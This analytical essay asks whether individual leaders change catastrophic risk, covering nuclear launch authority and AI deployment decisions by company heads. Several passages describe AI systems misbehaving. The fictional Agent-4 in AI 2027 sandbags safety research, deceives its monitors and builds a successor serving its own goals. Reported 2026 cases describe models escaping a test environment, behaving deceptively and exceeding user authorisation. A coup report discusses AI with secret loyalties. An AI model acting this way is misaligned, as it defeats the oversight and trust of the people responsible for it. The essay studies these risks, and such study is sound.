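An episode from 1962 shows why a written consent rule may not be enough. The engineer Martin Hellman describes it in a Stanford course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), drawing on the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali. The Soviet defence ministry drafted an order allowing General Issa Pliyev, the commander in Cuba, to use battlefield nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded and he lost contact with Moscow. The order needed two signatures but received only one. Hellman adds that Pliyev could almost certainly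 have used the weapons anyway, because locks that prevent unauthorised use were not yet widespread.

A British prime minister can also decide alone, but makes part of the decision in advance. Each new prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister has no deadline for this decision, which could take effect after his or her death, but must make it without knowing anything about the attack.

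### Sole authority in 2026

American presidents still have sole authority to order a nuclear strike, although 61 percent of Americans told pollsters in 2023 that this made them uncomfortable. In January 2025 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill that would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike. A bill from Representative Scott Peters would instead require the defence secretary to certify that an order for a first strike was valid and legal. Dumbacher thought such legislation was unlikely to advance because few members of Congress had signed on.

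Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, testified that the department is "increasing" the nuclear options available to the president (Klippenstein, 2026, *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*).

The war with Iran made the argument more urgent. On 7 April 2026, Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". The Los Angeles Times op-ed *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) argues that the danger of a president ordering a nuclear strike has never been greater. *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argues that Trump has many of the psychological characteristics that could lead to unwise use of nuclear weapons.

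Congress has struggled to restrain even conventional force. According to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, a resolution to end American involvement in the Iran war failed 48 to 51, even after the Republicans' heavy losses in the November elections. The new Congress may be more sympathetic, but the president could veto a bill limiting his nuclear authority, and he might refuse to follow it if it became law. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has responded to recent defence laws by denying that Congress can limit its power or by refusing to comply.

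There has been more agreement about the role of machines. In 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment, thinks the main danger from AI is that it could feed false information into warning and command systems. The commitment wouldn't prevent this, and it still allows each country to let one person decide.

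### Hellman's chain of events

Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war by breaking it into steps, as engineers do with reactor accidents. His 2008 analysis covered only a war that began with a crisis over Cuba:

annual risk = (triggers per year) × P(crisis | trigger) × P(nuclear use | crisis) × P(full-scale war | nuclear use).

He counted three possible triggers in 50 years, or 6 percent a year. One of the three led to a major crisis, so he set the second term, the chance that a trigger leads to such a crisis, at one third. Multiplying the two gives a 2 percent annual chance of a major crisis. The third term ranges from 10 to 50 percent.

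Hellman compared the resulting danger to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. At his figure of one catastrophic failure per plant every million years, the annual risk is 0.02 to 0.5 percent. This range implies that he also put the fourth term at 10 to 50 percent.

The third term covers most of the leader's choice, and its value comes from what participants said about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy put the chance of war at one third to one half. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at about 1 percent, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because they had not known that Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes or that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons.

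That correction is reasonable, but it concerns weapons that submarine captains and a general in Cuba might have fired. The third term therefore combines Kennedy and Khrushchev with everyone below them who could have used a nuclear weapon, so it does not estimate how likely either leader was to order a strike.

Kennedy's most dangerous choice may have been whether to order a conventional attack on Cuba. Hellman notes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the president and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. They had a week to reconsider because Kennedy persuaded newspapers to keep the crisis secret. He also had a second version of his televised speech, which announced that the air strikes had already taken place. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later said that Soviet forces would almost certainly have used nuclear weapons against an invasion. A rule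 about who may order a nuclear launch would not have covered the decision to invade.

In this later chapter, Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war from all causes at about 1 percent a year. He uses a constant rate because nobody can predict when the next crisis will come, though he thinks the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955.

### The leader in a fault tree

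Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, give the leader's decision a term of its own. They study the case in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. Their fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure, reduces to roughly this formula for each country:

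annual rate = (1 − c) × f₀ × p₀ × q₀ + c × f₁ × p₁ × q₁.

Here c is the fraction of time the two countries are in crisis, and f is the annual rate of serious false alarms. p is the probability that such an alarm reaches the leader as an apparent attack, and q is the probability that the leader then launches. The subscript 0 means normal times and 1 means a crisis.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the countries are in crisis 2 percent of the time. In normal times there are two serious false alarms a year, 1 percent of them reach the leader, and the leader launches in response to 1 percent of those. During a crisis, false alarms occur at a rate of ten a year, 10 percent reach the leader, and the leader launches in response to 20 percent of those. The annual rate of launches is then about 0.0042, or one in 240, and 95 percent of it comes from crises.

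The false-alarm figures have some basis in evidence, because records of American alarms from 1977 to 1983 are public. No comparable record exists for q, because no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. If leaders had faced five convincing warnings without launching, a q as high as 45 percent would still be compatible with the record at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In the example, raising q₁ from 1 to 50 percent raises the crisis term from one in 5,000 to one in 100.

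Barrett and colleagues represent such uncertain inputs as probability distributions and sample from them repeatedly in a simulation. They also consider a "Safe Calm" case, in which leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis. In the example, this amounts to setting q₀ to zero, which would hardly change the total.

The tree leaves out unauthorised launches, so all of its risk comes from leaders. It probably still understates how much a leader's character matters, because Barrett and colleagues treat crises as events leaders don't cause, when a reckless leader may cause more of them. If a new president doubled both the time spent in crisis and the chance of launching during one, the crisis term would quadruple.

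Rules can make a crisis more dangerous too. Barrett and colleagues assume that in normal times both satellites and radar must indicate an attack, but that during a crisis either is enough. In their *Appendix and Supplement*, they add that losing a sensor to apparent enemy action during a crisis would itself count as a sign of attack. More false warnings would then reach leaders when they were most inclined to believe them.

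### A wider model and the forecasts

*A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018) adds the routes that the fault tree leaves out. Its 14 scenarios include deliberate first strikes, mistaken retaliation, and accidental or terrorist explosions that escalate. An analyst who knew every probability would multiply them along each path and sum the results. The leader's decisions would enter this calculation several times, because believing a false warning is a different decision from starting a war deliberately, and the same person might be prone to one but not the other.

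Baum and colleagues do not give a total probability, because they think quantifying the paths would take more analysis than one paper can provide. The statistician Spencer Graves, who sketched an estimate from the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet false alarm of 1983, defends rougher methods. He says refusing to speculate in practice means treating the probability as negligible.

Recent estimates still differ greatly. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the danger before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the danger during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered gun, the annual risk rises from about 1 percent to about 17 percent. Even at the higher rate, the world would have had a 58 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next three years, so its survival is only weak evidence against that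 estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported much lower figures in 2024. Its median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Its median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 1 percent. Hellman's older rate of 1 percent a year would give about 19 percent over the same period, and it covers only full-scale war, not every nuclear war that would kill more than 10 million people. None of these figures is an estimate of existential catastrophe.

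None of the estimates depends on who is president. Slovic and McDermott and the Los Angeles Times contributor argue that the risk depends on the person in office, but they give no probability. To turn their argument into an estimate, an analyst would need separate values of c and q for Trump and for a typical president. Trump's public statements are a poor guide to those values. He told the United Nations that the world might end if anyone used nuclear weapons and later threatened Iran's civilisation, but the warning could have been rhetoric and the threat a bargaining tactic.

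### Arkhipov and Petrov

The two most famous near misses involved officers rather than heads of state. On Arkhipov's submarine, B-59, the temperature had passed 120 degrees Fahrenheit, and the Americans were dropping small depth charges to signal it to surface. Washington had sent Moscow its signalling procedure only after the crisis began, and Hellman suspects that the crew never received the details. According to the recollection of Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, Captain Savitsky shouted that war might already have started and that they would sink the Americans and die themselves. Other Soviet submariners have doubted this account.

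If Orlov was right, procedure, character and chance all contributed. The rules required other officers' consent. Arkhipov's calm mattered if he did talk down the captain, Savitsky. Arkhipov's presence was partly chance, because he was chief of staff for a group of four submarines and could sail on only one. But if Savitsky would have calmed down by himself, neither the rule nor Arkhipov was decisive.

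Hellman suggests that, if the reports are correct, the crew had about a 25 percent chance of using the torpedo, because one of the two officers wanted to. Two officers who would each agree half the time would both agree a quarter of the time. But if firing needed three officers' consent, the same reasoning would give 12.5 percent. He makes a similar estimate for a 1999 standoff at Pristina airport in Kosovo, when a British general refused an American superior's order because he feared a clash with Russian troops. Hellman starts from 50 percent because one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking. Two people are far too few to support such figures, especially when the incident is famous because they disagreed.

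Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that a real attack would have involved far more missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile engines.

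The false signal arose by chance, but Petrov's scepticism about it was at least partly personal. He believed that officers with purely military training would have been more likely to pass the warning on. Much of the story comes from his own interviews, and the biggest dispute is about what would have happened if he had reported an attack. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single warning source could have led to a launch, because commanders needed confirmation from several systems. The government had an interest in saying this, but with no missiles in the air, the radars would still have detected nothing, so Petrov's superiors would have had good reason to doubt his report.

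In the fault tree, Petrov's decision affects p, the chance that a false alarm reaches the leader. Arkhipov's decision doesn't appear in the tree, because the order to fire would have come from the submarine's own officers. Both cases support estimates of how often subordinates stop an escalation, but neither is evidence about q. They don't show what Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, would have done if he had received a convincing report and had ten minutes to decide.

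### Was it luck?

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that luck was necessary to avoid nuclear war in some past crises. He calls an outcome lucky if it did not depend on anyone's control, or came about even though control had failed. He thinks officials and scholars who credit every escape to good management become overconfident about the next crisis. His argument is strong for the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, because Kennedy could not have managed the risk from nuclear torpedoes he didn't know about.

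The strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais reviewed the known close calls and concluded that safeguards and cautious leaders explain the absence of nuclear war better than luck does. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of prompt launch options similarly argue that a president would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack, and could always wait.

The historical record can't settle the argument. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, notes that secrecy makes the list of close calls biased and incomplete. He thinks a fuller list could set a lower bound on the risk but not give a precise figure. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* shows that causes varied even within the Cuban missile crisis, where some incidents came from missing information and others from mistakes or the actions of subordinates.

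Pelopidas and Tertrais could both be partly right. Suppose that nine officers in ten would dismiss a false alarm like Petrov's. The safeguard would then work in nearly every incident, and each success would look like evidence of good design. But the chance of ten successes in a row would be only 35 percent, so such a record would require some luck, though each success was likely.

### Would a second person's consent help?

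The main proposals apply only to first use. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, would require the defence secretary to certify that a nuclear order was valid and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Either official could name a substitute, and the rule would not apply during an enemy attack. The Los Angeles Times contributor would at least require the president to consult congressional leaders. This is a weaker check, because the president could consult them and still give the order.

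Knight-Boyle raises objections to a second-consent rule. It might be unconstitutional to give an unelected official a veto over the commander-in-chief. A presidential appointee may not be independent. The second person might also be dead or out of reach during an attack, or the two might disagree until it was too late to respond. If an enemy expected either problem, the threat of retaliation would deter it less.

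The delay from requiring a second official matters mainly for retaliation. If the United States is considering whether to use a nuclear weapon first, there is usually time to find one. Knight-Boyle replies that officials could still dispute whether an attack was imminent enough to be exempt from the requirement, and that the confusion might weaken deterrence.

Suppose that the annual risk of an unwise American first strike is one in 5,000, and that a second person would block half of such orders. Requiring that person's consent would then prevent an average of one war every 10,000 years. If the wars were equally bad, the rule would be worth having unless it raised the annual risk of an enemy attack by more than one in 10,000. Nobody knows whether it would, but a narrow rule with named substitutes for the second person should have little effect on an enemy's expectations about retaliation.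 The case for such a rule is good, provided the second person does not owe the job to the president.

It would do almost nothing about false alarms. A president who believes a false warning thinks an attack has begun, so the exemption for enemy attacks would apply. Reducing that risk requires more time or better information. Barrett and colleagues found that keeping each country's missile submarines farther from the other's borders or lowering alert levels part of the time would reduce the risk. They caution that either step might affect the risk of deliberate war.

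William Perry, a former defence secretary, and the policy analyst Tom Collina would go further and end the option to launch on warning. Weaver objects that if both sides took their land-based missiles off alert, they might race to put them back on alert in a crisis, and whichever side finished first would be tempted to strike. Dumbacher describes another proposal, which would let the president decide during an attack but delay the launch until a set time. She expects the military to resist it because of its effect on deterrence and allies' confidence.

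The United States can wait longer before launching than these objections suggest. Many of its warheads are on submarines at sea, which could retaliate even if an attack destroyed the land-based missiles. A president who waits risks losing those missiles in a real attack, but that is a smaller harm than starting a nuclear war over a false alarm.

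## How do AI scenarios treat the people who decide on deployment?

Analysts of AI risk disagree about how much one person's choice to deploy a model matters. In one well-known scenario, the outcome depends on a vote by ten people. Some analysts instead combine everyone's choices into a single probability, or argue that competition would produce the same result whoever was in charge. The head of an AI company usually has weeks to decide whether to use or release a new model and can ask the engineers who tested it, while a president judging a missile warning may have less than ten minutes. Staff, directors and investors may influence the company head's decision, and a rival may release a similar model anyway.

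### The vote in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a fictional month-by-month account of a race to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. The leading American company, OpenBrain, builds a model called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any person. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it.

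When OpenBrain's researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some safety research, as if they had been doing it badly on purpose. Tools that monitor the model's internal activity also pick up signs of deception in tasks that give no reason for it. The safety team asks the company's leaders to stop using Agent-4, but the leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

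The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own goals, and AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the channel that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in dozens of outside researchers, and catches the copies contradicting each other about their work. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer systems. Humanity survives, and a committee of executives and officials controls a superintelligence.

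In both endings of AI 2027, the Oversight Committee hears the same arguments. Worried researchers warn that Agent-4 may be misaligned and that the whole project depends on it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which OpenBrain continues at almost full speed with extra safety training and monitoring.

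Whether one member can change the outcome depends on what happens in a tie. If work continues after a 5–5 vote, a 6–4 vote to slow down could have been reversed by any one of the six, but no single member could have reversed a 6–4 vote to continue. Before the vote, a member's influence depends on how the other nine are likely to vote. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, one member's vote decides the outcome about 25 percent of the time. If each has only a 20 percent chance of voting to slow down, it does so less than 2 percent of the time. The chief executive probably has more influence through the compromise than through a vote, because the compromise lets a nervous member feel cautious without stopping anything.

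Much of the outcome depends on what happens before the vote. Without the leak, there would have been no committee, and the company's leaders would have decided by themselves. Kokotajlo and colleagues also think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them. They then asked what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point. The two votes are therefore not a forecast of even odds. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they don't endorse much of what follows it.

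The race also continues after the cautious vote. OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, and the president restores it by closing five rival American projects and selling OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's supply from 20 to 50 percent. Some people later beg for more time to check whether the new superintelligence is safe, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

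AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be close to the lead at the start of 2026. It also drops the original story's assumption that OpenBrain could simply shut Agent-4 down. In this race, a committee at one company could stop its own model but not its competitors' models.

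*AI 2040: Plan A* describes a preferred future in which the main decision moves to governments. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040.

### How many people are in Carlsmith's estimate?

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* has no committee and no chief executive. Carlsmith, a philosopher, multiplied six probabilities covering the period to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

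0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

Carlsmith estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by combining six probabilities. The first two are the chance that it becomes feasible to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically, and the chance that people have strong incentives to build them. The third is the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is the chance that deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The last two are the chance that this disempowers nearly all of humanity, and the chance that the result is an existential catastrophe. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

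Decisions about deployment enter Carlsmith's estimate mainly through the fourth term, which he puts at 65 percent. He discusses why people might deploy a dangerous system, including competition, harm that falls mostly on others, and systems that deceive their developers. He also says that risk rises with the number of people able to deploy, because a larger group is more likely to include someone reckless, but he doesn't base the 65 percent on a stated number of deciders.

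That number strongly affects how much any one of them matters. Suppose the 65 percent comes entirely from equally risky companies that decide independently, any one of which could cause the disaster. The table shows how Carlsmith's original estimate would change if one company's chief executive never deployed a dangerous system.

| Number of companies | Chance that each one causes the disaster | Fourth term without one company | Total risk without one company |
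|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 41% | 41% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 19% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 5% | 63% | 5.0% |

A careful chief executive would eliminate the risk if there were only one company, but at one of five companies would lower it only from 5.1 to 4.5 percent. The companies' decisions probably aren't independent, though, because the companies use similar safety methods and a frightening accident at one could make the others more careful.

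### Would competition produce the same result?

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe would probably think that even the table pays too much attention to individuals. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 article for Lawfare, they argued that analysts who sort dangers into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm. It can be more useful to ask what conditions made the harm likely than what triggered it. Competition is one of those conditions, because it makes it harder for every company to be cautious. Replacing one company's chief executive wouldn't remove that pressure, since the successor would face the same rivals.

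*Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) argues that ethics boards, public consultation and voluntary principles need time and openness, and that *AI 2027* depicts a world with little of either. In the scenario, capabilities jump every month, and companies and governments guard their discoveries. On this reading, the committee would have been a weak safeguard regardless of who sat on it.

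*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humanity could lose control of its future through many small decisions, without anyone wanting power or deploying an obviously dangerous system. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Each time an organisation replaces people with AI, that need weakens a little, even if the replacement makes sense for the organisation. One manager who refused to automate would change almost nothing, and might lose business to competitors that did.

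Competition overrides a leader's choice less when the company has a larger lead. A company can pause for six months and still be first if it is a year ahead, but not if it is only a month ahead, unless its rivals pause too. The structural argument is therefore weaker for the original *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain dominates the American race, than for the later version with three close competitors. Leaders can also ease the competitive pressure by agreeing to slow down together or by supporting a law that binds everyone.

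The argument that competition pushes companies to release dangerous models is hard to test after the fact, because competition seems to explain a release when it happens, and a defender can say the pressure was too weak when a company holds a model back. A fairer test would be to predict that companies hold models back less often when their rivals are closer, and then see whether they do.

### Seizing power without many helpers

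Some uses of AI could make individuals matter more. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that nobody can seize or rule a country alone. Soldiers must follow orders and officials must keep the government running, and they can stop a coup if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

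Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors. The head of a state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. A few insiders could give AI systems secret loyalties, which the systems would build into their successors. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

*AI 2027* describes how a company's AI systems could become secretly loyal to its chief executive. If the document that sets an AI's goals tells it to obey the chief executive, he or she could order it to build the same loyalty into the next generation. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would probably be legal. Some members of their fictional committee fantasise about taking over the world. They hold off partly because they fear that their allies or the AI systems would betray them, and partly because researchers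 can now read the systems' reasoning, which makes secret loyalties harder to hide.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, to let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and to share powerful capabilities among several groups. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one developer. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the whole committee must approve changes to the AI's goals, and every member can read the others' conversations with it. These rules make it hard for one member to plot against the rest, but they do less to protect the public from the committee as a whole.

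Critics question whether a human coup and an AI takeover are separate dangers. If AI systems took over a country and handed it to the person who had asked them to, that would suggest alignment had worked. But a commenter on the report thinks a coup attempt would make it much easier for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If so, a person who attempts a coup could unintentionally cause an AI takeover.

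The safeguards also involve trade-offs. Sharing AI capabilities widely makes a single ruler less likely but gives lone attackers more capable tools. Merging the American projects, as the president does in *AI 2027*, reduces the pressure to race but leaves fewer people in control.

"AI-Enabled Coups" (Davidson et al., 2025) argues convincingly that a would-be dictator with advanced AI would no longer need the cooperation of many other people. How many leaders would attempt a coup is a separate question that depends heavily on their character. A careful chief executive and a careless one might both release a risky model because a rival is about to do the same. Competition gives them much less reason to install a secret loyalty, which would make a model covertly serve one person or a small group.

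### Who can stop a release in 2026?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, rules out deploying a model if the risk remaining after safety measures exceeds acceptable levels. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, the group consists of OpenAI staff, so its members work for the executives they advise. The Decoder reported when OpenAI set up a separate committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, that it can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, no longer belongs to it.

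Under OpenAI's earlier rules, as TRPlane described them, the company's leaders decided on releases and the board could reverse their decisions. This safeguard is weaker than requiring a second person's consent, because a release goes ahead unless the board acts. Directors also depend on what staff tell them. In August 2026, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) recorded that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given its duties to other groups. Such a reorganisation can affect what the board is told, even if everyone's formal powers stay the same.

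Other companies have also left the decision with senior executives. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy gave it to the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer. Meta's 2025 framework relied on a review by senior decision-makers.

Deciding whether to release a model is only part of the problem, because companies also use models internally. The committee in *AI 2027* votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 internally, and the public never gets access to it. OpenAI's framework covers internal use in only some cases. The company has since gone further, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it.

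The law limits deployment decisions but leaves them to companies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but they don't need an official's approval to release a model. The European Union's AI Act is stronger because the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, though the company normally first decides whether to release it. The American federal government has a review process, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that it was voluntary and that its details were not public.

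### Two companies, one summer

Events in the summer of 2026 allow a rare comparison between two chief executives. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing much of its model development for two weeks, according to Seetharaman. In early August, the company also slowed the release of a new model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

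Anthropic said the following week that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Days later, OpenAI announced it was pausing some model work. Axios noted that the companies seemed to have swapped roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious.

This comparison does not show that Altman is more careful than Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because their companies had different models and safeguards, and OpenAI had just suffered the more alarming incident. A useful comparison of their characters would require both leaders to judge the same model on the same evidence.

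Another chief executive of OpenAI would probably have paused too. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have followed if the company hadn't paused. The July break-in would have been just as embarrassing under anyone else. The pause was also short, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

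### Would someone else have released GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had improved in some ways, and was less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

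Altman ran OpenAI both when it released GPT-6 Astra and when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra 25 days later, so his character alone can't explain why the two decisions differed. The test results are a more likely reason. Still, a more reckless chief executive might have released both models, and a more cautious one might have released neither.

OpenAI's standard also seems to leave room for judgement. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra, the version that OpenAI did release. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The institute published this finding only after the release, but it suggests that there is no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable models.

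Shelving the model hurt OpenAI, though perhaps not enough to test a chief executive's resolve. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. But the company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and planned to build later versions on the same base model. A chief executive with no other competitive product would have had a much stronger reason to release the model.

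OpenAI's decision to hold back is some evidence against the claim that competition leaves leaders no choice, because a strong rival was ready to take its customers. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if waiting meant losing the race permanently. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should be making it. He argues that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns because they are trying to catch up.

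Most people in Altman's position would probably have shelved the model too. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and the company could still use the base model for later versions. The Safety Advisory Group's written recommendation would be much better evidence than press reports. If the group advised against release and OpenAI routinely follows its advice, another chief executive would have made little difference. If the group favoured release or was divided, Altman's own judgement mattered more. A longer record from several companies would also help, especially if it showed how often leaders released models against their safety staff's advice.

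### Who can replace the chief executive?

Formal powers over a release may have little effect if the board can't remove a chief executive who ignores them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal right to fire Altman, saying he had lost its confidence, but it didn't have enough support to keep him out. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own employees. Two of the three directors who had fired him then resigned.

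Anthropic's filing for a public share offering in October 2026 describes a different division of control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, through a company in which each has one vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be independent, elects and can remove most of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to act through the directors it chooses.

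In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from Harvard Law that investors could override the company's safety mission. The founders' votes make that much less likely, so the question becomes whether the founders and the trust would stop one another.

Amodei has one vote in seven, and by one estimate he owned only about 2 percent of the company before the filing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. His influence may be greater than his formal share suggests, because his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, also has one of the seven votes. If the other founders voted at random, one founder voting alone would be on the winning side about 66 percent of the time, and the siblings voting together would be on it 81 percent of the time. Daniela Amodei will also sit on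 the committee that handles board nominations, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. These votes help determine who could overrule the person who releases a model, though none of them is about a particular release.

If Amodei left and another founder took over, Anthropic would probably make similar decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the seven founders left OpenAI to pursue a shared view of AI safety, and some have known each other for more than a decade. This makes the company less dependent on one person's temperament, but it won't help much if all seven are wrong about the same thing. An outsider chosen by the trust's directors might decide differently. One case of those directors blocking a release Amodei wanted would be better evidence of their independence than anything in the filing.

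Elon Musk comes closer to sole authority at SpaceX, which also develops AI. According to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026), he has a claim to about 42 percent of the company's cash flows but controls more than 80 percent of the votes. Other shareholders have almost no say, and directors who opposed him would have little chance of keeping their seats. A different person in his post could therefore change a decision more easily than at Anthropic, where a new chief executive would still answer to the trust's directors. It is harder to say whether a different person would be more cautious, because a company that is behind has a strong reason to take risks under any leader. The best evidence would be what Musk does with a competitive model that fails SpaceX's own safety tests.

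## Does history show that a different leader would have made a difference?

Nobody can rerun OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra with another chief executive in charge. Researchers can compare thousands of past leaders, but circumstances help determine who holds power. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) points out that American presidents are more likely to win re-election in a boom than in a recession, and that coups are rarer when an economy is growing fast. A country that expects a war may also pick a leader who is willing to fight. If the war comes, that leader will seem to have caused it, even if any other leader would have fought it too.

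Chance can also produce differences that look like the effects of leadership. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) shuffled the order in which the mayors of large American cities had served, so that mayors were matched with years when someone else was in office. The shuffled mayors still appeared to explain 61 percent of the variation in employment, and 34 percent after Berry and Fowler allowed for lasting differences between cities. Booms and slumps last for years, so employment tends to differ from one run of years to the next whoever is in office.

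The modern evidence mostly supports the sociologist Max Weber, who held that individuals can matter a great deal, but only where bureaucracy or tradition doesn't constrain them. People were arguing about this long before anyone had the data. Tolstoy thought famous leaders were only labels for events they did not control, while the historian Thomas Carlyle thought a few great men made history.

### Deaths in office

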